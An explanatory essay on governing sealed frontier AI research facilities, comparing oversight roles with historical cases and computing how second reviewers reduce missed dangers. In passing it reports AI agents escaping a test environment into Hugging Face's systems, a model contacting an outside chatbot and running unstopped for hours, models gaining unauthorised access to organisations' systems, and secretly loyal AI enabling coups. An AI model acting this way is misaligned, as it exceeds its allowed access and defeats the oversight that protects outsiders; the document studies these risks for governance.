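# Can one manager govern a sealed AI research facility, and who checks the checker?

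## What is a sealed AI research facility, and what does governing one involve?

A sealed AI research facility is a site where people build or test advanced AI systems and where the operator restricts network connections, the staff who may enter or log in, and the information that may leave. These systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A company trains such a model by running computations on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, the model.

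Governing such a site means deciding who may start work, who reviews those decisions, who can stop the work, and how people outside learn what is happening. Many organisations give one manager day-to-day authority, and a sealed site has an extra reason to do so because each additional person with full access could leak information. Whether this arrangement is safe depends on who else can see the work and what they can do about it.

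### The three parts of a seal

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, has produced a detailed public blueprint. Security Level 5, or SL5, is the top of a five-step scale published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, and means protection that could plausibly hold off the best-equipped state intelligence services. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion.

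The network they describe is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It contains smaller zones for the weights, where computers run only code that staff have tested and signed. The outgoing line from each zone can physically carry so little data that this limit should prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers travel on encrypted disks or similar media.

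Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff vetting, from baseline checks up to interviews with the employee and with referees. Only staff at the highest level may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and even they must go in pairs. The researchers are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

The limits on information cover the weights, the research methods, and the models' inputs and outputs. Staff sign confidentiality terms, which at the upper levels still bind them after they leave. Research methods have been exposed before. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models.

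### Degrees of sealing

The mildest form is a sandbox, an isolated software environment inside an ordinary company network, meant to let a model run without accessing anything outside it. A sandbox places no new restrictions on staff.

OpenAI went further in October 2026 and cut off internet access for training its most advanced models. It now trains them using what Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world" of stored web pages. In July, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then cut back its outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, and its own test agents found weaknesses in almost every one of those services, according to Business Standard's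 *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's researchers still direct their experiments remotely, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, so the workplace itself is not sealed.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that real separation would practically require research teams to move into the data centres, in Iowa or wherever else they are. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he also doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company acting alone. Thiergart and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to extend the seal to offices. An office in San Francisco could join the air-gapped network over encrypted links if it met every rule that applies to the data centre. They list as an open question whether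 anyone can secure such long links against a hostile state.

A facility that only runs finished models is probably easier to seal than one that does research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that would only run trained models, and argues that they could be built today with proven technology. Research involves far more people. An OpenAI security engineer cited by InfoCom described thousands of researchers who build, change and test the training environments. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) presents the most extreme design, a single US government project with air-gapped data centres.

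There is no public evidence that a fully sealed frontier AI laboratory exists. Thiergart and colleagues want to make one possible by 2028 or 2029, and they concede that some of their requirements depart significantly from current practice. According to AI Frontiers, Google claimed in its Gemini 2.5 fact sheet to align with level 2 of the RAND scale, but outsiders cannot say exactly where each company stands. In the view of the newsletter ailabwatch, companies are not really planning for level 5. The Task Force thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but advising on a standard does not commit either company to meeting it.

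Plans for state-backed sites are even harder to verify. JNS's *Are Israel and the United States planning a joint AI hub* reports a Hudson Institute account of a highly secure American-Israeli research campus in the Negev desert, but the US State Department told JNS it could not confirm the details. Public sources also cannot rule out that a government is running a site in secret.

### Harm before release

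A seal matters partly because AI systems can be dangerous before the public can use them, while companies are using them internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. This period before release usually lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), and staff may have a version with more capabilities or weaker safety filters than the one customers eventually get.

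Some models may never be released. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that at that stage, a model's value to the company comes increasingly from the research it does in-house, more than from sales to customers. Stix and colleagues also think companies will probably keep a growing number of their most advanced systems to themselves, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

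Hastings-Woodhouse lists several things that can go wrong in the meantime: theft of the weights, misuse by the developers themselves, and a model escaping human control, perhaps before its training is complete. She also raises the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research until people can no longer reliably monitor it. Theft and misuse by insiders are familiar dangers in any laboratory that holds something valuable. Loss of control was conjectural for a long time, but it is less so since the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. That incident was limited and does not establish how likely a catastrophic loss of control is, but it does show that a model can harm outsiders while it is still officially confined to the laboratory.

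California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them.

### Four jobs, and who holds them

Suppose a research team inside a sealed facility wants to begin a training run. The run would use most of the site's chips for three months and should produce a model more capable than any the site has built. The request involves four jobs. Someone does the work, someone decides whether it goes ahead, someone checks that decision, and someone can stop the run once it has begun.

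In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a similar division for the whole AI industry between the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They write that the companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Inside one facility, it also helps to separate building from deciding, because the researchers who want the run and the person who approves it may have different reasons to say yes.

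The team prepares the data and code, writes the request, and sets out what it expects the model to be able to do and how it will test for danger during training. The manager, who has day-to-day authority over the facility's work, can refuse the request, approve it, or approve it on conditions, for instance that the team pauses every two weeks to test the half-trained model.

Before the manager decides, a reviewer reads the same request. A reviewer is a checker who can examine and report but cannot order anything. The reviewer might report in writing that the proposed tests would miss the ability that worries everybody. The manager can read that opinion and still go ahead.

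A supervisor is a checker who can also give the manager orders, including an order to stop the work. At a company, the supervisor may be a senior executive, and at a government site, an official in the responsible department. A supervisor who hears of the reviewer's objection can tell the manager to hold the run until the team has better tests.

Internal audit is a team inside the organisation that tests its controls and reports to the board rather than to the executives. Some months after this run, auditors might check the files on the last twenty approvals to see whether the review came before the decision each time, and whether anyone carried out the fortnightly tests. They would not normally judge whether this particular run was wise. The board, at the top of the organisation, appoints the senior executives, receives the auditors' findings, and sets the limits within which the manager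 may decide alone. It could, for example, reserve every run above a certain size for its own vote.

Finally, governing a facility involves stop authority, the recognised right to halt a training run, a test or the use of a model without first getting anyone's agreement. The manager will normally have it. Each facility chooses, openly or by default, whether the engineer on the night shift has it too.

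One person can hold several of these jobs, and in a small laboratory may hold all of them, but some combinations are worse than others. A manager who checks her own decision adds little, because she will probably overlook whatever she missed the first time. If only the manager who approved a run can stop it, she has to admit a mistake, possibly an expensive one, to do so. Letting the people who do the work also stop it seems much better, since they are likely to see trouble first, though they will occasionally stop it needlessly.

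### What supervisors lose behind a seal

An ordinary company has checkers it didn't appoint. Customers complain, journalists publish its failures, and competitors look for its weaknesses. Even an unwelcome disclosure by a rival can be useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure, reviewed roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

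The restrictions that keep spies out of a sealed facility also keep out most of these people, leaving mainly the chain of command. In the example, the supervisor may know about the training run only from the manager's monthly report, and she can mislead him in it without lying. She can reduce a page and a half of the reviewer's objections to a line saying that the review is complete and the team is addressing its comments. If he asks for the underlying documents, she can correctly reply that he lacks the clearance to read them.

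Certifying the seal can raise the same problem. Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from the US government's standard for rooms that hold classified material, but they have the chief security officer or the site security manager approve the site. An outsider would have to rely on someone inside the organisation to say whether the seal was sound.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concludes that policymakers and the public are poorly equipped to measure the risks of internal use because they have too little visibility into it. Secrecy also hurts companies that behave well. As ailabwatch points out, they have no way to demonstrate their level of security, so competitors will reasonably suspect them of cutting corners.

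None of this follows from sealing alone. A seal limits how many people see the work, but it doesn't require them all to answer to the manager. A supervisor could place his own vetted person inside the site, or insist on reading the reviewer's reports in full. Either step reduces secrecy somewhat, so anyone who puts secrecy first will be tempted to skip both.

### Being able to stop, and deciding to

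Much of the governance of a sealed facility depends on a distinction that Rosenbacke and colleagues draw between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. In the training run, this is a command that reliably halts the computation. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. Independence here means that they do not rely on the person they are checking for management, money or technical judgement. In the training run, institutional control is an engineer who has seen the worrying test result, knows that she may give the command, and does not expect to lose her job for it.

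Rules for the model cover only the technical half of governing a facility. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct prohibits its models from ever resisting correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the machine but note that it doesn't settle who holds the shutdown switch or who decides to use it.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows that staff can notice a problem long before they stop it. A model in training had reached an outside chatbot that it was not supposed to contact. According to Clubic, which draws on OpenAI's incident report, staff received a top-priority alert less than twelve minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and a human reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The model went on working for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. These timings do not show whether the people involved lacked the means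 to stop the model sooner, the authority to do so, or a clear idea of what they were looking at.

An air gap makes the institutional half of governance more important because it rules out a remote off-switch. In the government project that Hastings-Woodhouse outlines, even the President's order to halt a training run would have to go through one designated person inside.

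## When does putting one person in charge work, and when does it fail?

The case for putting one person in charge of a sealed facility rests on speed, secrecy, consistency and accountability. Speed is the most obvious advantage. Suppose that halfway through the three-month training run, a test at two in the morning shows an ability that nobody expected. A manager with sole authority can halt the run within minutes, while a committee of five first has to reach its members, each of whom needs clearance to see the result.

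A secret is easier to keep among fewer people because each person with full access adds a chance of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among n people is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 1% for one person and about 18% for twenty. The 1% is only an illustration, but the risk grows with the number of people whatever the individual chance is.

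Committees can also be inconsistent in a way that one person can avoid. Suppose three people must vote on a run, and they agree that it should go ahead only if the tests are adequate and the weights are secure. The first thinks both conditions hold. The second trusts the tests but not the security, and the third trusts the security but not the tests. A majority then believes that each condition holds, but a majority also votes against the run. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The research team cannot work out from the committee's views what to fix. A single manager may be wrong, but she can give reasons that match her decision.

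Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the US Navy's reactor programme, held that responsibility can rest only with an individual. He argued that if nobody can identify the person who was responsible for a failure, then nobody was ever really responsible for it.

These are good arguments, but they assume that the one person is competent and honest, or that somebody will notice if she isn't.

### Groves and the committee above him

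The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had been drifting until the US Army put Leslie Groves in charge in September 1942. Groves was a forceful engineer officer who had managed the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to obtain a site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority rating for the project's materials, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

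Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, had wanted to set up a committee and let it choose the manager, but the Army appointed Groves while officials were still discussing the committee, according to *Final decisions that led to Y-12*, a site history from the Y-12 National Security Complex. Groves called on Bush to tell him he had the job, and Bush hurriedly sought assurances about him from senior people in the War Department. Six days later, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, named the members of the new Military Policy Committee, which would supervise Groves. Stimson had proposed seven or nine members, but Groves objected and asked for three, because he could keep three people well informed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Military Policy Committee*. That reason is sensible, but a manager who wanted fewer people asking questions would also give it.

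The committee still had power over Groves. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) puts the committee in "general charge" of the project, including plans for using the bomb, and Groves in "executive charge" of the work. The committee reported to the Vice President, Stimson and the Army's Chief of Staff, and asked them for further instructions. It estimated the total cost at about $400 million, of which the Army had $85 million in hand, and recommended that the President seek at least $315 million more from Congress. It also wanted its superiors to decide whether the government would cover contractors' liability for accidents and how much to share with the British. Groves could move fast within the project, but he could not fund it himself or settle its foreign relations.

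The project had reviewers too. In November 1942 a panel of industrial engineers reviewed the whole project from a manufacturing standpoint and gave gaseous diffusion, one of the ways to separate bomb-grade uranium, the best chance of success. They considered the rival electromagnetic method impractical at its existing capacity, since it would need at least 22,000 separation cells to produce a kilogram a day, and they recommended a pilot plant of 110 cells. The project later built a much larger electromagnetic plant, which enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex history, the method might have gone no further without strong support from James Conant, Bush's alternate on the committee. The managers were probably right to overrule their reviewers. The panel was also not very independent, as three of the four engineers who did the work came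 from DuPont, the company that the Army wanted to build its plutonium plants.

Groves was not clearly separate from the committee that supervised him. According to the same history, Stimson first named Groves as the Army's member of the committee and replaced him with another general later that day. Yet Bush's report, written almost three months later, still lists Groves as a member. The committee's record of its discussion about where to use the first bomb also came from Groves, who signed the minutes. Most of those present at that meeting favoured a Japanese fleet at the harbour of Truk.

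By 1945 the use of the bomb was even further from his control. Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which first met in May and was made up almost entirely of civilians. The committee had a panel of leading project scientists, which the Nuclear Museum describes as partly an attempt to calm colleagues who were unhappy about possible military use.

Groves's case is good evidence that one manager can run an enormous secret project while technically literate people above him control the money. It is weaker evidence about projects whose product is an AI model. His plants made material that other people had to assemble into a weapon, load onto an aircraft and drop, and each step gave somebody a chance to refuse. Staff can use a trained model where they trained it, as soon as it is finished. Whoever is in charge of building the model may therefore also control its use, unless someone has deliberately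 separated the two roles.

### Rickover's programme and the law that protects it

Naval Reactors, the office that designs and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, is probably the best example of a single manager being good for safety. Rickover led it for more than thirty years. When he left, President Reagan signed an executive order to preserve the structure Rickover had built (Reagan Library, 1982).

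Under the order, one director heads both halves of the programme, in the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and the President must approve the appointment. The term is eight years, and the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy can end it early only if both agree. The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations on the Navy side, but can also go directly to either Secretary.

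Together these rules protect the director from pressure to hurry. If an admiral wants a submarine back at sea and the director thinks its reactor needs more work, the admiral cannot dismiss the director, and neither can the Secretary of the Navy acting alone. A later president could normally revoke an executive order, but Congress gave this one the force of law in the defence authorisation act for 1985. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, which Congress added in December 2025, again keeps the order in force until Congress changes it.

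The director's powers cover everything from research and design to operation, repair and disposal, and include a say in choosing and training the reactors' operators. The director also writes and enforces the programme's safety standards. The same person therefore runs the reactors and regulates them, a combination that should worry anyone designing a sealed AI facility.

Even so, the safety record is excellent. The Navy claims more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Two American nuclear submarines have sunk, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, but investigators did not trace either loss to a nuclear accident. Outsiders can check some of this. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new naval reactor designs, although it does not license them. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the programme's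 facilities in 1991 and found their environmental, health and safety practices adequate. The Environmental Protection Agency has sampled water and sediment in harbours that nuclear ships use, which does not require access to the reactors.

In 1985, three years after Rickover left, the Secretary of the Navy censured him for accepting gifts worth tens of thousands of dollars from General Dynamics, which built submarines under his supervision. His technical mastery and long tenure had not prevented this, and the safety reviews were not designed to find it.

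The programme's technical qualification for directors and its harbour-water measurements would be hard to copy for AI. A reactor director can master a mature body of physics and engineering, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities in AI models can surprise even their developers. An eight-year term would also be strange in so young a field, since a director whose term ended in 2026 would have started in 2018, before any chatbot of the current kind existed. A leaking reactor leaves traces in the water that an outsider can measure, but a badly governed AI laboratory may leave none until something has gone wrong. The director's protection from dismissal would be much easier to copy, but it would be the most dangerous part to copy on its own.

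### The Responsible Official

US biosafety rules also put a single person in charge, though of something narrower. The government lists as "select agents" the pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Every laboratory registered to hold them must have a Responsible Official, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* allows each laboratory only one at a time.

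The federal programme approves this person after a security check by the FBI. The official must have the authority to act for the whole laboratory and must ensure it follows the rules. Each year the official arranges an inspection of every registered space and holds drills to test the plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. If a procedure for killing a pathogen fails and the laboratory cannot explain why, the official must tell the regulators immediately by phone or email.

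The Responsible Official does not have to be the laboratory's director, so one person can be accountable for the research and another for compliance. Under the manual, the official must communicate with upper management and facility directors, among others. The official knows the site from the inside, and regulators know the official's name.

Relying on one person can fail simply because that person is on holiday. The rules therefore provide for alternates, who also need federal approval and must be able to take over the official's full authority. The official also has to be physically present, and phone or video contact does not count. Inspectors have still found gaps. Training material from the Federal Select Agent Program describes a laboratory where the official and the alternate were sometimes both out of town, so neither could respond to an accident on site.

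According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official/Alternate Responsible Official Responsibilities* (2023), the responsible official may have colleagues train staff, keep records or draft plans, but keeps overall responsibility for what they do.

The government can learn of problems in two ways without relying on the official. Everyone with access must receive contact details for government hotlines that take anonymous reports. Federal inspectors also visit, using the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Responsible Official*. Much of the checklist repeats the regulation's wording, with boxes for yes, no and not applicable. Completed copies count as sensitive information and are not public. An inspector could presumably tick the box for annual inspections without learning whether those inspections were any good.

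Of the arrangements described so far, this one would probably be the easiest to adopt at an AI facility. A government could require each site to name an official and a deputy, approve both, and insist that one of them always be present. It would be harder to say what the official should enforce. A biology laboratory has validated procedures for killing a virus, and staff can test whether the virus is dead. An AI facility's official could confirm that the team had run its tests before training resumed, but there is not yet a validated procedure for showing that a powerful model is harmless.

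### Barings and the manager who kept the books

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, then Britain's oldest merchant bank. He managed the traders, and from 1992 he also managed settlement, the office that confirms each trade, handles the payments and keeps the records. Banks normally separate the two jobs because settlement staff are the first to notice when a trader's reports don't match the exchange's records.

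In its 1995 report on the collapse, the Board of Banking Supervision, a body attached to the Bank of England, reconstructed how Leeson hid his losses. He put losing trades into an account numbered 88888 and had the account left out of the trading reports sent to London. He transferred false profits into the accounts that London could see. When the exchange demanded deposits to cover the losing positions, he asked London for the money and gave misleading reasons for needing it.

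| Date | Hidden losses to date |
|---|---|
| End of 1992 | £2 million |
| End of 1993 | £23 million |
| End of 1994 | £208 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |

Leeson reported a profit of £28.5 million for 1994, a year in which he lost about £185 million. His losses eventually exceeded the bank's entire worth, and the Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1.

Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994 and reported that Leeson could override the controls, because he could both make trades and decide how the office recorded them. They recommended that he give up his settlement duties. Local managers accepted the recommendation but did not carry it out. About three-quarters of the final loss built up in the first two months of 1995, so removing him from settlement even at the end of 1994 might have saved the bank.

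On paper, Leeson had plenty of supervisors in Singapore and London, but after the collapse they disagreed about which of them had been responsible for him. He was not powerful, but he escaped control because he wrote the records they used to judge him. The cash leaving London was the one thing he could not falsify, and the people who sent it did not insist on finding out where it went.

A manager at an AI facility who chooses the safety tests, has her own staff run them and writes the summary for her supervisor is in Leeson's position, even if she is entirely honest. She might be too optimistic about a model she has spent a year on. Her supervisor would be worse off than Leeson's in one respect, because trading losses eventually have to be paid, which is how Leeson's fraud came to light, but nothing comparable ensures that a neglected risk in a model is discovered.

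### The 2025 shutdown at Fort Detrick

The Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick in Maryland studies viruses such as Ebola at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. It belongs to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). On 29 April 2025 its work stopped on orders from its own chain of command. In 2019, by contrast, an outside regulator had closed the Army's separate laboratory on the same base, as Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020) recounts.

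An NIH spokesperson first blamed the shutdown on "personnel issues involving contract staff" that had compromised the safety culture, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.-Led HHS Has Shut Down Federal Lab*. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya later said that a contractor had sabotaged a co-worker's protective equipment. The contractor has since lost the job, according to The Blaze's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute*. The DisInformation Chronicle, an investigative newsletter, reported that the contractor had cut holes in a colleague's containment suit and that the FBI was investigating.

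HHS put the facility's director, Connie Schmaljohn, on leave. An unnamed HHS official said she had delayed the response by not immediately reporting the incident up the chain of command, according to Fox News' *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations*. The official also mentioned an earlier incident, in November. Maryland lawmakers later dated the main incident to 10 March, seven weeks before the halt, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026).

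If that account is right, the director's superiors relied on her to tell them about a possible Ebola exposure, and the arrangement failed when she was slow to do so. But the account comes from those superiors, and it blames someone below them. Gizmodo's writer doubted the official rationale because the restructuring of HHS under its new Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had been so chaotic. According to The DisInformation Chronicle, Jeffery Taubenberger uncovered the safety violations on his first day as NIAID's acting director. If so, a supervisor who went looking could have found them earlier. A laboratory that holds Ebola virus must also have a Responsible Official and post instructions for reaching the anonymous hotlines, so the director should not have been the only channel. Among other things, officials have yet to explain whether anyone used the other channels.

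Almost a year after the halt, the lawmakers were still asking what the FBI had found, what had happened to the employees on leave, and why NIH had moved the facility to a different division. They wrote as if the shutdown had ended and asked when. That same month, WFMD, a local radio station, described the laboratory as largely inactive and reported that the delegation wanted to know when work could resume. The area's own members of Congress apparently could not tell from outside whether the site was open.

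There are signs that the facility is returning to work. In February 2026 the biosafety committee at NIH (2026) approved a plan to manage existing coronavirus stocks, with a member of the facility's staff attending. In June, according to the minutes from NIH (2026), it approved work with Ebola and Marburg viruses at the highest containment level, subject to a further review. The June plans came from Heinz Feldmann, a virologist who took over the facility in August 2025, according to an email described in The DisInformation Chronicle's *Whistleblower Documents Highlight Serious Safety Concerns for NIH Virus Lab in Montana*. The minutes record approvals of plans, but do not establish that experiments have restarted. Leadership at NIAID, the level above the facility, has also been unsettled. HealthDay's *Acting NIAID Chief Steps Down Amid Ebola, Hantavirus Concerns* (2026) reported that Taubenberger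 left in May 2026 and that NIAID still had no permanent director.

Of these cases, this one is physically the closest to a sealed AI laboratory. The hazard keeps casual visitors out, few people can judge the work, and news gets out mainly through the management. But the timescale differs. Seven weeks was too long for a damaged suit, and it would be far too long for an AI incident like the one at OpenAI in September 2026, which lasted less than three hours.

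### Sole command as a danger in itself

Besides making mistakes or hiding them, a single manager might use the AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, that sole command of very capable AI systems could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country.

The report starts from the observation that people who seize power have always needed help. A would-be dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the government running, and coups often fail because enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials, refusal would no longer be much of an obstacle. The report describes three ways this could happen. A leader might replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone might train a secret loyalty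 into systems that others, such as the armed forces, then adopt. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or cyberattacks.

The sole manager of a sealed facility would be well placed for the second and third, because she decides who may inspect the training and can use a new model before anyone outside knows it exists. Hastings-Woodhouse lists internal power grabs among the emergencies for which a government AI project should have a detailed response plan, alongside theft of the weights and threats of military action.

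The risk of a coup is worth taking seriously because a successful one might be irreversible, and because people who want this kind of power have more reason than others to seek the job. The probability is lower, though, because a coup would require AI systems able to replace large numbers of skilled and armed people, and because hardly any manager would attempt one.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend, among other things, that several parties share access to the most powerful systems and that auditors look for hidden loyalties. The main reply, from Rickover, is that dividing command also divides responsibility. Three people who must all approve a training run may each assume that the other two have read the test results, and if the run goes badly, each can say that the others agreed. The Barings case supports this reply, since Leeson's many supervisors each had a reason to think that someone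 else was watching him.

The reply is a strong argument against running a facility by committee, but a much weaker one against taking particular powers away from the manager. A facility can leave the decisions to one manager while other people control the records, the budget and whether she keeps her job. She remains responsible for her decisions, just as the Responsible Official remains responsible for work that colleagues carry out.

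This is the difference between an accountable manager and an unchecked one, and it has little to do with rank. Groves commanded a vast project, but he depended on others for money and instructions. Leeson ran a small overseas office, yet he was effectively unchecked for two and a half years because he controlled what his supervisors knew. The director of Naval Reactors is a harder case, because the director both operates and regulates the program and is very difficult to remove. A good outcome there depends heavily on choosing the right person and on outsiders who can test the results for themselves.

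The coup argument complicates this, because accountability mostly works after the fact. A manager who abuses her position can lose her job or go to prison, but only if the institutions around her are still stronger than she is. Someone else therefore has to approve in advance the few decisions that could make her stronger than those institutions. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what AI systems may do. Requiring the board's consent would cause little delay, since teams prepare such steps over weeks or months. The manager could still halt a training run at any time without asking anyone.

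## How many errors does a second reviewer catch?

Requiring a second person's consent for a facility's most dangerous steps takes time and reduces secrecy. The benefit depends on how the facility combines the two opinions and how often both people make the same mistake.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it. In a polyarchy, one person's approval is enough. A hierarchy lets fewer bad projects through than a polyarchy but blocks more good ones.

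### What a veto costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a facility decides whether to allow 200 work proposals a year, and that 4 of them are dangerous. Each reviewer misses 10% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly objects to 5% of the safe ones. Reviewers cannot give orders, so suppose also that the facility has a standing rule to hold any work they object to.

In an average year, one reviewer lets through 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 dangerous proposals, or two every five years. She also holds up 0.05 × 196 = 9.8 safe ones.

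Suppose a second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently. If either can stop the work, a dangerous proposal gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. That is 0.04 dangerous proposals a year, or one every 25 years. But either reviewer can also object to a safe proposal by mistake, so together they hold up 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of safe proposals, about 19 a year.

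If the work stops only when both reviewers object, a danger gets through whenever either one misses it. This happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time, or 0.76 times a year, which is nearly twice as often as with one reviewer. A facility can adopt this rule without noticing. If the manager relies on a reviewer to spot problems but decides for herself whether each objection is justified, a dangerous proposal stops only when both recognise the danger.

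| Rule | Dangers missed per year | Safe proposals stopped per year |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.4 | 9.8 |
| Two reviewers, either can stop | 0.04 | 19.1 |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Three reviewers, any one can stop | 0.004 | 28.0 |
| Three reviewers, two must object | 0.11 | 1.4 |

The arrangement in the last row does better than a single reviewer on both counts, but it requires three people with full access. In a later article, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given the cost of each extra evaluation.

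In the example, a second reviewer with a veto prevents 0.36 missed dangers a year and causes about 9.3 extra false stops. Leaving aside her salary and the risk of leaks, she is worth having if a missed danger does more than about 26 times as much harm as a false stop. For a third reviewer with a veto, the threshold is about 246 times. An escaped model may easily do that much harm, but a research team that loses 28 safe proposals a year to mistaken objections will probably start looking for ways to avoid review.

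### Mistakes that reviewers share

The calculation assumed that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is a stricter condition than independence from the manager. Two reviewers who are independent of her can still miss the same danger if both read the same incomplete test report. This is a shared-cause error, a mistake that several checkers make because they share the same data, training or pressures.

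A widely used way to quantify the problem comes from the nuclear industry. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, wrote that when one person checks another's work, complete independence between their errors is "most unusual". They defined five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the formulas for these levels from the handbook's final edition of 1983. The formulas give the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed, where N is the second person's own error rate. The table applies them to the two reviewers with a veto, so N is 0.1.

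| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses what the first missed | Both miss a danger | Dangers missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 0.09 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.22 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 0.40 |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages of the two extremes. High dependence is equivalent to the second reviewer copying the first one's mistake half the time and judging for herself the other half, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55. Under moderate dependence she copies one time in seven, and under low dependence one time in twenty.

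A highly dependent second reviewer is still useful, since she cuts missed dangers from 0.4 a year to 0.22. If the two reviewers' mistaken objections overlap in the same way, the pair hold up between 14 and 15 safe proposals a year, compared with 19 for two independent reviewers. Adding her has exactly half the effect of adding an independent reviewer, both on missed dangers and on safe proposals held up.

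Yang and Park point out that the handbook gives no documented technical basis for the weights, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Swain and Guttmann openly acknowledged the lack of a basis and hoped that others would verify what they called their speculations.

Yang and Park estimated copying shares from records of students who operated a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of steps in a start-up procedure, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's figure for moderate dependence. But each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both steps failed. The same person also performed both steps in each pair, and that person is more likely to repeat a mistake than a separate reviewer would be. The formulas are better for showing how quickly the benefit of a second reviewer can shrink than for predicting what a particular reviewer will catch.

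### Where shared mistakes come from

Swain and Guttmann expected dependence to be stronger between people of similar status, training and responsibility. They used a tax return to show how it arises. A man who adds up his figures again in the same way will probably repeat any slip. He is more likely to catch it if he adds the column from bottom to top, and if he waits a day, his second attempt at the arithmetic is practically independent of the first. But if he misread an ambiguous instruction, he will probably misread it again the next day. A tax firm working separately would not repeat his arithmetic slips, but it cannot tell when a believable record of his expenses is wrong.

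A reviewer who works from the manager's summary depends on information from the person she is checking, as Barings' managers in London did when they relied on Leeson's records. Even if she is more capable than the manager and fully independent, she may catch nothing that the summary leaves out.

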